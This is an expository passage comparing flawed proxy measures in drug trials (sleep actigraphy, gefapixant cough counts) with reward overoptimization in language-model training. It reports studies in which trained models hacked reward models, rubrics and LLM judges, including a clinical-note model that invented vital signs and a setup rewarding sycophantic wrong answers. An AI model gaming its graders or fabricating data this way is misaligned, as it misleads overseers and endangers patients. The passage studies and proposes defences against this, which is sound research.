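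Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Developers cannot do that when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is encouraging, although their method is designed to maximize that score. They chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for a traffic simulation to 0.9 for the insulin simulation. Learning the actual correlation would require independent evidence about the true reward.

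### Rare answers with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that much can go wrong even at a small KL divergence if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Developers often take a small divergence as a sign that little can have gone wrong.

Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. A policy that produces such answers with probability 10/t adds about 10 points or more to its average proxy score. When t is 1,000, the policy does this 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. When t is a million, the divergence is only about 0.0003, so the policy is almost indistinguishable from the starting policy and no more useful, despite its higher proxy score. If the chance of such an error is e^(−t)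 instead, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 however large t is, which a KL penalty can discourage.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the best policy grow without bound.

Two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave scores that looked roughly bell-shaped on most samples, which suggests light-tailed errors. A direct search for text with extreme scores found none that scored high enough to outweigh the KL penalty. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it could have missed such cases.

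If errors are usually light-tailed, the fall in quality in Gao and colleagues' experiment needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved points also tend to make answers bad, as the tornado answer would illustrate. They add that Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier-tailed errors. On either account, a proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to its errors at the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) locates the problem of overoptimization in the region where high-quality responses concentrate.

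### Retraining the proxy

One remedy is to stop periodically, collect new judgments on the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, its final gold score would be b × d × log k higher than with a single proxy. In the invented example, four stages would raise the reinforcement learning score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add up.

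Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and most of the improvement came in the first three. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. None of the methods the researchers tried eliminated overoptimization completely.

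Two choices mattered most. Training each new proxy on all the judgments collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting from the original policy each round was safest. Policies carried over from the previous round started out already damaged and had lost much of the variety in their outputs. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold score never rose above zero, even though better feedback had improved the proxy.

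These results support retraining, but they do not directly test Gao and colleagues' estimate. That estimate is for a single optimization run divided into stages, while the best method here restarted optimization from the beginning each time.

### The same fall with written criteria

Many developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each request. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs) checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is easier to inspect than a single learned score, but a policy can still overoptimize it.

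Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, they graded the model on a separate set of 1,000 difficult health questions with both this judge and a stronger one from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

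A judge that is always too harsh or too lenient by the same amount would shift a curve without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, and the curves alone cannot rule this out. They also found that late outputs had become more uniform and template-like, which is consistent with the policy having learned shortcuts.

The proposed remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Ignoring about half of them raised the average score on the science questions late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The run that used all the criteria had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have helped more, but knowing when to stop would have required a stronger judge.

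*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), also on medical advice, reports a larger fall. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, that test whether the answer gets the main decision right. By the physicians' criteria, the model hacked its proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because it scored lower than before training. The same judge applied both sets of criteria, so the difference comes from the criteria. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

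The researchers traced much of this to the way the rubric adds up points. An answer that misses the urgent decision can make up the lost points with easy, unrequested advice. They found this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness by requiring answers to meet all the criteria in a group, without rewording the criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none.

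The evidence therefore points to both optimization pressure and a badly constructed measure, whose faults were already visible in ordinary answers. The KL penalty again behaved like early stopping, because raising it restored the physicians' score only once the policy had stopped learning.

### Compared with a dose-response curve

A curve of gold score against optimization pressure resembles a drug's dose-response curve, but it is much easier to produce. A developer can save the policy every few steps and grade every version on the same questions. With best-of-n, one large pool of answers yields estimates for every smaller n. In a drug trial, each dose needs its own group of patients, so investigators usually test only a few doses. The main comparison in CAST was between drug and placebo, so it could not show whether a lower dose would have done less harm.

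KL divergence, the horizontal axis, is a less dependable measure of optimization pressure in training. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so the same divergence can reflect very different amounts of pressure, just as 10 milligrams of two drugs can differ in strength. Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

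Not every proxy produces a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Because it still ranks the answers perfectly, choosing the highest-scoring one never does harm. With other proxies, real quality may improve steadily or decline immediately. The rise and fall has now appeared with both reward models and rubrics, but a developer cannot assume that a particular run will follow Gao and colleagues' formulas.

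The vertical axis has a deeper problem, because the gold model is itself only a model of what people want. Gao and colleagues' experiment shows proxies diverging from the gold model that labelled their training data, but it cannot detect the gold model's own errors. If both models score a bad answer highly, it appears on the curve as an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train their chatbot on the gold model as a best-case comparison because they had found that a policy could hack that model too under enough optimization pressure.

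Two capable judges can also reach opposite verdicts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two LLM judges compared science answers from before and after training without a rubric. One judge picked the untrained model's answer about 1% of the time, and the other about 90%. The same training run would have looked like a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which judge a developer had treated as the gold standard.

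## A sleep tracker under sedatives and a note-writing model that invented vital signs

Checking a proxy against a better measure helps only if the check covers the cases where people will later rely on the proxy. Researchers often validate a proxy on ordinary cases and then use it to judge an intervention that changes what the cases are like. Wrist-worn sleep trackers are open to this problem when the wearer takes a sedative, as are LLM judges when developers train a model against them.

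### Scoring stillness as sleep

Actigraphy estimates sleep from movement. A device on the wrist records acceleration, and software turns the signal into an activity count for each minute. To score a minute, a typical algorithm takes its count and adds a fifth of the count for each adjacent minute and a twenty-fifth of the count for each minute two away. It scores the minute as wake if the total exceeds a threshold, often 40, and as sleep otherwise.

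The reference method is polysomnography, which uses electrodes to record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, usually for a night in a laboratory. It measures sleep far more directly than a tracker does, but few people would put up with it for weeks at home.

Actigraphy works because stillness and sleep usually go together. But people tend to stop moving well before their brain activity changes, as *The feasibility and reliability of actigraphy to monitor sleep* explains in a study of intensive-care patients. People with insomnia are harder to track because they may lie still for long periods while awake, according to *Actigraphy in studies on insomnia*.

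*Estimating sleep duration* compared the two methods on the same night in 831 people and found that actigraphy overestimated sleep by 46.8 minutes on average. The overestimate was greater in people who slept less, probably because they spent more time lying awake. For most people, the error was between a 51-minute underestimate and a 146-minute overestimate.

Changing the threshold can remove the average error. In *Comparison and Validation of Actigraphy Algorithms Using a Large Community Dataset*, one widely used algorithm had an average error of only about a minute with a threshold of 40. It overestimated sleep at 80 and considerably underestimated it at 20. Even at 40, individual errors ran to about 90 minutes in either direction. A threshold chosen this way also suits only people whose amount of movement is similar to that of the group used to choose it.

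### What a sedative changes

A sedative may help people sleep more, but it may also make them move less while awake, so that the algorithm scores more of their waking time as sleep. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects from the score alone.

Among 34 older adults treated for chronic insomnia, actigraphy detected about 95% of sleep but only 36% of wakefulness. Suppose someone with those rates spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for six. One hypothetical drug adds no sleep but makes the person move less, so actigraphy detects only 20% of wakefulness. Another adds an hour of sleep and doesn't change the detection rates.

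| | Real sleep (minutes) | Waking time scored as sleep | Total scored sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 360 | 77 | 419 |
| Drug that only reduces movement | 360 | 96 | 438 |
| Drug that adds an hour of sleep | 420 | 38 | 437 |

Actigraphy would show about 19 extra minutes of sleep for each drug, which would be a false benefit for one and only a third of the true benefit for the other. Actigraphy can also understate a treatment's effect. In the 34 older adults, who had received either a sleeping pill or behavioural therapy, it captured only part of the treatments' effect on time awake.

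There is little direct evidence on how well sleep trackers work in people taking sleeping pills. *Comparison of actigraphy and polysomnography to assess effects of zolpidem* (Peterson, Chiao and colleagues, 2012) studied eleven healthy people for four consecutive nights in a research unit. After one untreated night, each person took a placebo, 5 mg of zolpidem and 10 mg of zolpidem over the next three nights, in random order. They wore activity monitors on the wrist and upper arm while polysomnography recorded their sleep.

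At 5 mg, polysomnography and the wrist monitor's estimate both showed significantly less time awake after people first fell asleep. (The abstract also reports that total sleep time decreased at this dose, which is probably an error, since less time awake should mean more sleep.) At 10 mg, neither showed a significant change. Wrist movement fell significantly at both doses, so at 10 mg people moved less without any detectable change in their sleep.

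This is what one would expect if zolpidem made people stiller as well as sleepier, but eleven people are too few to establish that. It would be odd for a real effect on sleep at 5 mg to vanish at 10 mg, so the missing effect may be due to chance. The armband showed no significant fall in movement at either dose. Actigraphy's estimates of sleep were also closer to polysomnography on the zolpidem nights than on the others, which seems to be evidence against the stillness explanation.

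Closer agreement on drug nights does not settle whether actigraphy measures the drug's effect correctly. A trial compares a drug with a placebo, so what matters is whether the error is the same in both arms:

measured effect = real effect + (error with the drug − error with placebo)

If actigraphy overestimates sleep by 45 minutes on placebo and by 15 minutes on the drug, it understates the drug's benefit by half an hour, even though it is more accurate on drug nights. If it overestimates by 45 minutes in both arms, its estimate of the benefit is correct because the large errors cancel when the arms are compared.

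Peterson and colleagues suggest that raw activity counts may be better than estimated sleep for detecting drug effects. That is reasonable for testing whether a drug has any effect, but less movement is much weaker evidence that people slept better.

An older experiment suggests more clearly that a sedative can change what stillness indicates, although it concerned daytime sleepiness. Roehrs and colleagues (2000), in *Effects of sleep loss on waking actigraphy*, gave 17 healthy volunteers 50 mg of diphenhydramine, a sedating antihistamine, on a morning after eight hours in bed. On other mornings the same people took a placebo after eight, four or no hours in bed. They wore activity monitors all day and took five tests of how quickly they fell asleep.

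On the sleep tests, the drug's effect fell between those of a four-hour night and a night without sleep. On actigraphy, which records movement, its effect was similar to that of a night without sleep. Roehrs and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the measures' different sensitivities, but if actigraphy were only a less sensitive measure of sleepiness, it should still have placed the drug between the two nights. The drug may have reduced movement more than sleepiness alone would, though with 17 people the mismatch could also be noise.

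In its 2007 practice guidance, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine judged that actigraphy had proven useful for assessing response to insomnia treatment, and nothing here overturns that for treatments in general. Neither drug experiment showed scored sleep rising without an equal rise in real sleep, but they do make it plausible. If it happened, the cause would be a misread sensor, unlike in CAST, where a separate harmful effect of the drugs killed patients. It would also violate Prentice's fourth condition, because the same amount of scored sleep would mean less real sleep with the drug than without it.

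### A judge that rewarded invented vital signs

The evidence is better in machine learning, where researchers can produce thousands of treated cases and inspect each one. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. An LLM judge scored the notes for completeness, giving up to two points for each of nine elements, such as the patient's history, the examination and the vital signs.

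The judge could see the transcript, but its instructions were to check only whether the note documented each element. In one conversation, the doctor said the patient's vital signs looked completely normal but gave no numbers. The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, and precise figures for breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen. The judge gave this note 18 out of 18 points. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model that the researchers used as their reference for real quality, gave it 0.5 out of 1 and counted six invented values.

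Before training, only 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a developer who read a few notes and compared the judge's scores with an expert's would probably conclude that this fault hardly mattered.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested whether the choice of notes for that comparison affects the result of training. The reference model graded eight notes, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's instructions to correct the disagreements it found. GPT-5.6 Sol could make only changes that the eight notes justified, so it could not draw on general knowledge to add a rule against invention.

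In one version of the experiment, the eight notes were ordinary outputs of the untrained model. In the other, which the researchers call envelope sampling, they first trained a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge to see where optimization would lead. They then drew the eight notes from that copy, using a filter that slightly favoured notes the copy was less likely to write.

They then trained the original model against each corrected judge, with three runs per version, and had the reference model grade notes on 16 new conversations.

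| Training updates | Quality, judge corrected on ordinary notes | Quality, judge corrected on envelope notes | Three or more invented vital signs, ordinary | Three or more invented vital signs, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

The original judge's completeness score rose in both versions, from 0.830 to 0.875 with the ordinary notes and to 0.852 with the envelope notes, so anyone watching only that score would have preferred the model that invented more. After 32 updates the two versions were indistinguishable, and a developer who stopped checking then would have missed the problem.

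Correcting the judge on ordinary notes helped little. In one set of runs, 64 updates against the uncorrected judge produced 15 bad notes out of 64, compared with 13 when the judge was corrected on ordinary notes and none when it was corrected on envelope notes.

The rewritten instructions help explain this. In the one pair the paper prints in full, both versions warn against inventing vital signs. But the version based on ordinary notes normally caps a note with an unsupported claim at one point out of two for that element, and gives zero to a note that omits the element. A note could therefore still score higher by inventing numbers than by leaving them out. The version based on envelope notes gives zero for any made-up set of numbers. The ordinary notes seem to have revealed the kind of error but not how bad it could get.

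The size of the benefit is uncertain. At 128 updates, the ordinary version produced 38 bad notes out of 192 (19.8%, with a 95% interval from 4.7% to 42.2%), and 26 of the 38 came from a single run. The quality gap between the versions is more certain, at 0.095 with an interval from 0.049 to 0.150. When the researchers kept one pair of corrected judges and repeated the training twice, the envelope version produced 10 bad notes out of 128 and the ordinary version produced 15, a much smaller difference.

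The better judge did not clearly improve the model either. Quality rose from 0.651 to 0.658 and bad notes fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but both changes are well within the noise. Envelope sampling did prevent most of the damage from training.

A single earlier run with different models showed a similar pattern. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 17.4% after correction on ordinary notes and fell to 0.2% after correction on envelope notes. Even in the successful version, 65% of notes contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 72% before training.

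### Why ordinary samples miss the error

Dandapanthula and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a developer can lose by training against a corrected judge. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, as in the earlier sections (their own β is the reciprocal), it is

regret ≤ (1 / 2β) × C × V

Regret is the shortfall compared with training directly on the true reward. It includes both output quality and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

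The factor 1/2β reflects optimization pressure. Halving the penalty β doubles the bound if nothing else changes, because a policy under a weaker penalty can exploit an error more.

V is the variance of the judge's remaining error across the outputs the developer samples for labelling. If the judge overrates every output by the same amount, V is zero and the error does no harm in training.

C measures how badly the sample covers the outputs that training might produce. It is based on the ratio of an output's probability under a trained policy to its probability of entering the sample. C is the largest such ratio across all outputs and all policies on a path between the one trained on the corrected judge and the one trained on the true reward. If training can make an output 1,000 times as common as it is in the sample, C is at least 1,000.

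The earlier hypothetical example of answers with invented figures shows how C and V interact. One output in 100,000 scored a point above the rest, and training with β at 0.1 raised their share of the policy's outputs to 18%. Suppose these high-scoring outputs are actually no better than the rest.

If the developer labels ordinary outputs, V is only 0.00001, so the judge looks almost perfect. But C is about 18,000, so the bound is 0.9 points. The bound is loose, since the actual regret is about 0.16, but it correctly shows that a tiny average error can matter.

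If the developer labels outputs from the trained policy instead, C falls to about 1.2. V rises to about 0.15 because the error is now common in the sample, and the bound is still 0.9. Moving the sample doesn't reduce the risk by itself, but it makes the error easy to find, and correcting the judge on those outputs brings V down towards zero.

The same arithmetic applies to the clinical notes. If 1.6% of ordinary notes contain three or more invented vital signs, a sample of eight has about a 12% chance of including one. In the run against the uncorrected judge, 15 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight would have about an 88% chance. A developer would need to label about 130 ordinary notes to reach the same chance.

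If the judge overrates several faults by different amounts, a model trained against it concentrates on the most overrated one, so sampling from that model reveals little about the others. Once the developer has corrected the first fault, further training can shift the model to the next.

The envelope deals with this by giving each output the highest probability it would have under any plausible policy, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Plausible policies are those trained on scores within a set distance of the judge's scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved that no other way of sampling has a lower worst-case C across these policies. The guarantee assumes the true reward also lies within that distance, which they acknowledge developers usually cannot verify.

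In a simulation, the judge overrated four faults by different amounts. Regret was about 4.0 with no correction. Sampling from the judge-trained policy left it above 3.4, while envelope sampling brought it below 0.2 with 64 labels.

The refinement made little difference for the clinical notes. After 64 updates, correction on unfiltered notes from the judge-trained copy led to 1 bad note out of 192, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary notes. Of the 24 notes that each of the two successful methods picked across the three runs, 17 were the same. Most of the benefit therefore came from training against the judge first and reading the resulting notes.

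### Wrong answers that the judge preferred

A second experiment largely isolates the effect of sampling. A 27-billion-parameter model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It could give only the right answer or the user's. The researchers supplied facts that supported the right answer, so the model was wrong only 3.1% of the time. They deliberately made the judge overrate the wrong answers by telling it to reward agreement with the user.

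Because each question had only two possible answers, the researchers could use the formula to calculate the exact effect of training without training a model. In this calculation, optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

They then replaced the judge's score with the true score for each answer they labelled. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still 33.5%, because about 97% of those labels were for correct answers, where the judge's scores had done no harm. Half the answers drawn by envelope sampling were wrong, and labelling 256 of its draws reduced the error rate to 2.1%, lower than before training. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary draws.

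These figures help show which outputs to check, but they show little about how well a correction generalizes. Each label fixed the score of one answer to one question and didn't change how the judge scored other questions. In the clinical experiment, eight notes led to a general rule, which is closer to what a developer needs but depends on whoever writes it.

The harm also grew steeply with optimization pressure. The uncorrected judge raised the error rate only to 6.4% with a KL penalty of 1, but to 37.7% with a penalty of 0.25, the setting used above, and to 89.5% with a penalty of 0.125. A judge that passes a check at one level of pressure may fail at a higher one, just as evidence about a sleep tracker at 5 mg of a drug may not hold at 10 mg.

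### Validating the measure under treatment

Validating a measure on ordinary cases shows how large its error is before anyone intervenes, but evaluating an intervention requires knowing whether the intervention changes that error. Investigators testing a sleeping pill could record some patients in both arms with polysomnography as well as actigraphy, at the dose under test, and see whether the two methods give the same difference between drug and placebo. To check a judge, developers could label outputs from the starting model and from a model trained against the judge with the optimization pressure they plan to use.

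Such a check can be no more reliable than its reference, and treatment can affect the reference too. *The feasibility and reliability of actigraphy to monitor sleep* notes that sedating drugs often alter brain waves, which made sleep stages harder to distinguish. Polysomnography is still a better measure of sleep than stillness is, but it may be least reliable in heavily sedated patients.

Dandapanthula and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because no physicians graded their notes. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the grades used to correct the judge and was also used to check whether the correction had worked. If it missed a fault that became common during training, neither step would have revealed the fault. The counts of invented vital signs are fairly trustworthy, since anyone can check whether a number appears in a transcript. The quality scores depend much more on the model's grading, and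 they don't independently validate outcomes. Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, which sells software for writing clinical notes, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the problem can be fixed.

The two failures differ in how the cases that the measure misreads become common. A sedative makes people stiller as a side effect, regardless of the tracker's score, while training increases whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. A company that screened hundreds of sedatives by actigraphy and kept the highest scorers might likewise end up with the drugs best at keeping people still.

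Developers have a practical advantage over drug investigators, who can only see how a measure behaves under treatment by giving the drug to people. Developers can train a copy of the model against a judge they doubt, read the copy's worst outputs and discard it before anyone uses it.

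## The cough counter in the gefapixant trials

Merck developed gefapixant for people who cough for years, either with no cause that doctors can find or despite treatment for the likely cause. The drug blocks P2X3, a receptor on airway nerves that can trigger a cough. Merck measured the drug's effect by counting coughs with a partly automated system. The FDA refused approval in January 2022, mainly because nobody had shown that the count was reliable. Merck then fixed the count, but the FDA rejected the drug again.

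The second refusal depended on more than the accuracy of the cough count. Even an accurate count can be a poor guide to how patients feel, and a drug can lower a good measure by too little to matter.

Merck ran two large trials, COUGH-1 with 730 patients and COUGH-2 with 1,314. Patients took a placebo, 15 mg of gefapixant or 45 mg twice a day. The primary endpoint was coughs per hour over a 24-hour recording, measured at week 12 in COUGH-1 and week 24 in COUGH-2. The lower dose had no detectable effect on cough frequency, so Merck sought approval only for the higher one.

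### From a chest sensor to a cough count

Merck's *Pulmonary-Allergy Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) describes the three steps of the measuring system, VitaloJAK. First, the patient wears a recorder with one sensor stuck to the breastbone and a microphone clipped to the clothes. An algorithm then cuts out silence and sounds that are not coughs, because the trials produced thousands of 24-hour recordings, too many to listen to in full. Finally, a trained analyst listens to what is left while watching the sound wave on a screen, and marks each cough.

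The FDA had cleared the recorder, but only as a device for recording sound. After Stacy Chin's *FDA Opening Remarks* (2023), Rachel Bean, an FDA medical officer, described the problems with the other two steps to the agency's outside advisers. Merck had used three compression algorithms that were not equivalent, and it had no standard process for choosing among them. It had no evidence that analysts marked the same coughs in a shortened recording as in a full one, or that different analysts performed equally well.

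Merck did have some earlier evidence from a test on 60 patients, in which a median of 99.7% of coughs remained in the shortened recordings. But analysts in that test counted coughs only in the full recordings, so the test could not show whether people count the same number when they hear the shortened version.

After the refusal, Merck took 66 recordings at random from the two trials and had different analysts count the full and shortened versions. The counts differed by less than 0.2 coughs an hour on average, while the average patient in the sample coughed 28.5 times an hour. In a second study, five analysts counted the same 20 recordings, and Merck found no significant variation between them (p = 0.80). Twenty recordings is a small sample for ruling out differences, though the variation stayed within a limit that Merck fixed in advance. Agreement between analysts also doesn't show that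 their counts were correct, because they could all have made the same mistake, such as counting throat-clearing as coughing.

Merck then recompressed nearly all the trial recordings with a single algorithm that used only the chest sensor, which picks up less background noise. Analysts who did not know each patient's treatment recounted the coughs.

| Reduction in cough frequency relative to placebo, 45 mg | COUGH-2 (week 24) | COUGH-1 (week 12) |
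|---|---|---|
| Original count | 14.64% (p = 0.031) | 18.45% (p = 0.041) |
| Recount | 14.6% (p = 0.030) | 17.0% (p = 0.057) |
| 95% interval for the recount | 1.5% to 26.0% | −0.6% to 31.5% |

Patients' cough rates ranged from less than one an hour to more than a thousand, so the statisticians used logarithms, which compare proportional changes. In COUGH-2, the typical count fell to 37% of its starting level on the drug and to 43% on placebo. Before rounding, the drug figure was about 15% lower than the placebo figure.

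The recount changed the estimates very little. It raised the p-value in COUGH-1 from 0.041 to 0.057, which are almost the same as evidence about the drug. But the new value was above the usual 0.05 threshold, which mattered because the FDA generally expects two trials that are each convincing on their own.

Merck and the FDA could both appeal to prespecification. Merck's prespecified analysis used the original counts and succeeded in both trials. The FDA applied the same statistical model to the recount because it considered the original counting method unvalidated. Merck also presented an analysis that filled in missing values, which restored the 8.8% of COUGH-1 patients the first model had left out and gave p = 0.049. The original plan did not cover replacing the counting method after the trials had ended, so it offered no basis for choosing among these results. The FDA's choice seems more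 defensible, but only because it kept the model fixed and changed the data for a stated reason.

 The filling-in of missing values, by contrast, was a new choice that Merck made after seeing the results.

Nothing in this record shows that the drug caused the algorithm to make errors. People made the final cough count, and a different compression method produced nearly the same result. As with the sleep tracker, only an error that differed between the trial arms would distort the comparison.

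### Fewer coughs and feeling better

At the end of each trial, patients rated the change in their cough on a seven-step scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse". The FDA's (2023) briefing document for its advisers compares these ratings with the change in each patient's cough count. The rank correlation was 0.32 in COUGH-1 and 0.30 in COUGH-2, and a second method gave 0.15 and 0.23. At a correlation of 0.3, patients' ranks on one measure account for only about 9% of the variation in their ranks on the other.

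In the 45 mg arm of COUGH-2, patients who reported more improvement had larger median falls in cough frequency. The median fall was 13.9 coughs an hour among patients who felt very much improved, 10.9 among the much improved, 6.8 among the minimally improved and 4.4 among those who felt no change. Individuals within each group varied greatly, but the FDA went too far in concluding that changes in cough frequency occurred independently of patients' own reports of improvement.

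The ratings may also be part of the problem. Patients had to remember how bad their cough had been three or six months earlier, and the FDA had warned Merck in 2017 that such recall is prone to error. A count from a single day is noisy too, and frequency is only one aspect of a cough, which can also be harsh or painful, or come in long fits.

As CAST showed, comparing trial arms is more useful than correlating outcomes across patients. In COUGH-2, patients on 15 mg coughed about as often as patients on placebo. Yet 75% of them improved by at least 1.3 points on the Leicester Cough Questionnaire, a 19-question survey scored from 3 to 21, compared with 77% on the high dose and 69% on placebo. If the difference between the low dose and placebo is real, patients can report feeling better without coughing less. But it may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

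The high dose's advantage on the questionnaire is sensitive to how missing answers are counted. The percentages above cover only patients who filled it in at week 24, and more patients had stopped taking the drug than the placebo. When the FDA counted patients with missing answers as not improved, the gap narrowed, with 63% improving on the high dose and 59% on placebo.

The drug's effect on taste made these results harder to interpret. Taste buds use related receptors, and 65% of patients on 45 mg had some disturbance or loss of taste, compared with 7% on placebo. The effect typically began within two days, and the consent form had told patients about it, so many of them could work out that they were on the drug. Knowing this could easily affect their ratings. It might even lower their cough counts, because people can hold back a cough to some extent, and counts in the placebo arms had already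 fallen by more than half.

The FDA examined whether taste disturbance was associated with a larger reduction in cough. In COUGH-2, cough counts among patients on 45 mg fell to 33% of their starting level in those with taste disturbance and to 44% in those without it. Counts also fell to 44% in placebo patients without taste disturbance. Two explanations fit this pattern equally well. The drug may have worked only in people who could tell they were taking it, or patients whose receptors it blocked more completely may have had both more taste loss and less coughing. The data cannot separate these explanations because patients were not randomized to taste disturbance. The pattern was also weaker in COUGH-1, where counts fell to 39% with taste disturbance and 44% without it. A placebo that also altered taste would have allowed a much better test.

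### One or two coughs an hour

Merck chose the size of both trials by assuming that the drug would reduce coughing by 30% relative to placebo, roughly what an earlier, smaller trial had found. The trials had a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect that large, but the actual effect was about half that size.

The drug's effect looks even smaller in absolute terms. By the end of COUGH-2, the median patient coughed 9.8 fewer times an hour on the drug and 8.7 fewer on placebo. In COUGH-1, the figures were 10.5 and 8.9. The drug therefore prevented between one and two coughs an hour in patients who had started at about 20. That is about 26 to 38 fewer coughs a day, a difference the FDA doubted patients would notice.

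The strongest argument for gefapixant is probably that it may help a few patients a lot, even though its average benefit is small. Cough counts fell by at least 70% in 33% of patients on the drug and 27% on placebo in COUGH-2, and in 30% and 23% in COUGH-1. That is about one extra patient with a large reduction for every 15 treated. However, the trials' prespecified comparison, which used a reduction of at least 30%, found no significant difference in either trial. The FDA also could not find any group of patients, identifiable before treatment, who were more likely to respond.

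Merck and the FDA had agreed in 2017 to use cough frequency as the primary endpoint, but they never agreed how far it had to fall for a patient to benefit. The trials therefore had a prespecified criterion for statistical success but none for a worthwhile result, and the argument about how large a reduction was enough began only after the results were in.

The FDA put that argument to its outside advisers on 17 November 2023. They voted 12 to 1 that the evidence did not show a clinically meaningful benefit. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Pulmonary-Allergy Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), several members accepted that one trial's result was statistically significant but questioned whether the reduction meant much to patients. Some worried about unblinding, and some thought coughing fits or incontinence would have been better endpoints. The dissenting member thought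 any reduction could be worthwhile. Hardly any members were concerned about safety.

Merck (2023) disagreed with the committee, but in December 2023 the FDA refused approval again, this time because the application lacked substantial evidence that the drug worked. Regulators elsewhere had judged largely the same trials and approved gefapixant, Japan on the day of the first American refusal, Switzerland in 2022, and the European Union in September 2023. Deciding how much benefit justifies a drug with few serious risks is partly a value judgment, and better cough counting would not have made the regulators agree.

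Later results for the same class of drug have been mixed. GSK's *Camlipixant phase III results update* (July 2026) reported that camlipixant, which blocks the same receptor, significantly reduced cough frequency at week 12 in one trial but not at week 24 in another. GSK stopped developing it for cough, and Gardner (2026), in *GSK shelves cough drug acquired in $2B deal*, counts it as the third drug in the class to fail. A summary published with GSK's announcement describes its side effects as similar to placebo's. If so, the successful trial is some evidence that blocking this receptor can reduce coughing even when patients can't easily guess their treatment. A drug that works differently may do better. Trevi Therapeutics had positive mid-stage results in June for nalbuphine, which acts on opioid receptors (Osborne, 2026, *Can’t hack it?*).

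Gefapixant's main problem was that its effect was too small to clearly matter to patients. Doubts about unblinding and about whether cough counts reflected how patients felt made it harder to argue that the small effect was worth having.

### Regrading a model's outputs

Merck could recount the coughs because it had kept the recordings. A developer who saves a policy's outputs at each stage of training can likewise rescore them, at far lower cost. Usually, a held-out grader, which was not used in training, scores outputs from before and after training.

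Model developers also need to consider the size of a gain separately from its statistical significance, because they can run tests large enough to make a tiny gain significant. Suppose a new model's answers beat the old model's in 50.5% of 100,000 comparisons. The result would be highly significant (p is about 0.002), but the new model would win only 5 more comparisons per thousand than it would with an even split. A developer who decides beforehand what win rate would justify a release avoids the argument that Merck and the FDA had after the trials.

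Blinding is also easy in principle, since the developer can remove version names and shuffle the outputs. But the outputs themselves may reveal which version wrote them, much as taste disturbance could reveal who was taking gefapixant. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models such as GPT-4 could often recognize their own writing, and that models better at recognizing it were also more biased towards it. A grader from the same family as the policy may therefore never be fully blind.

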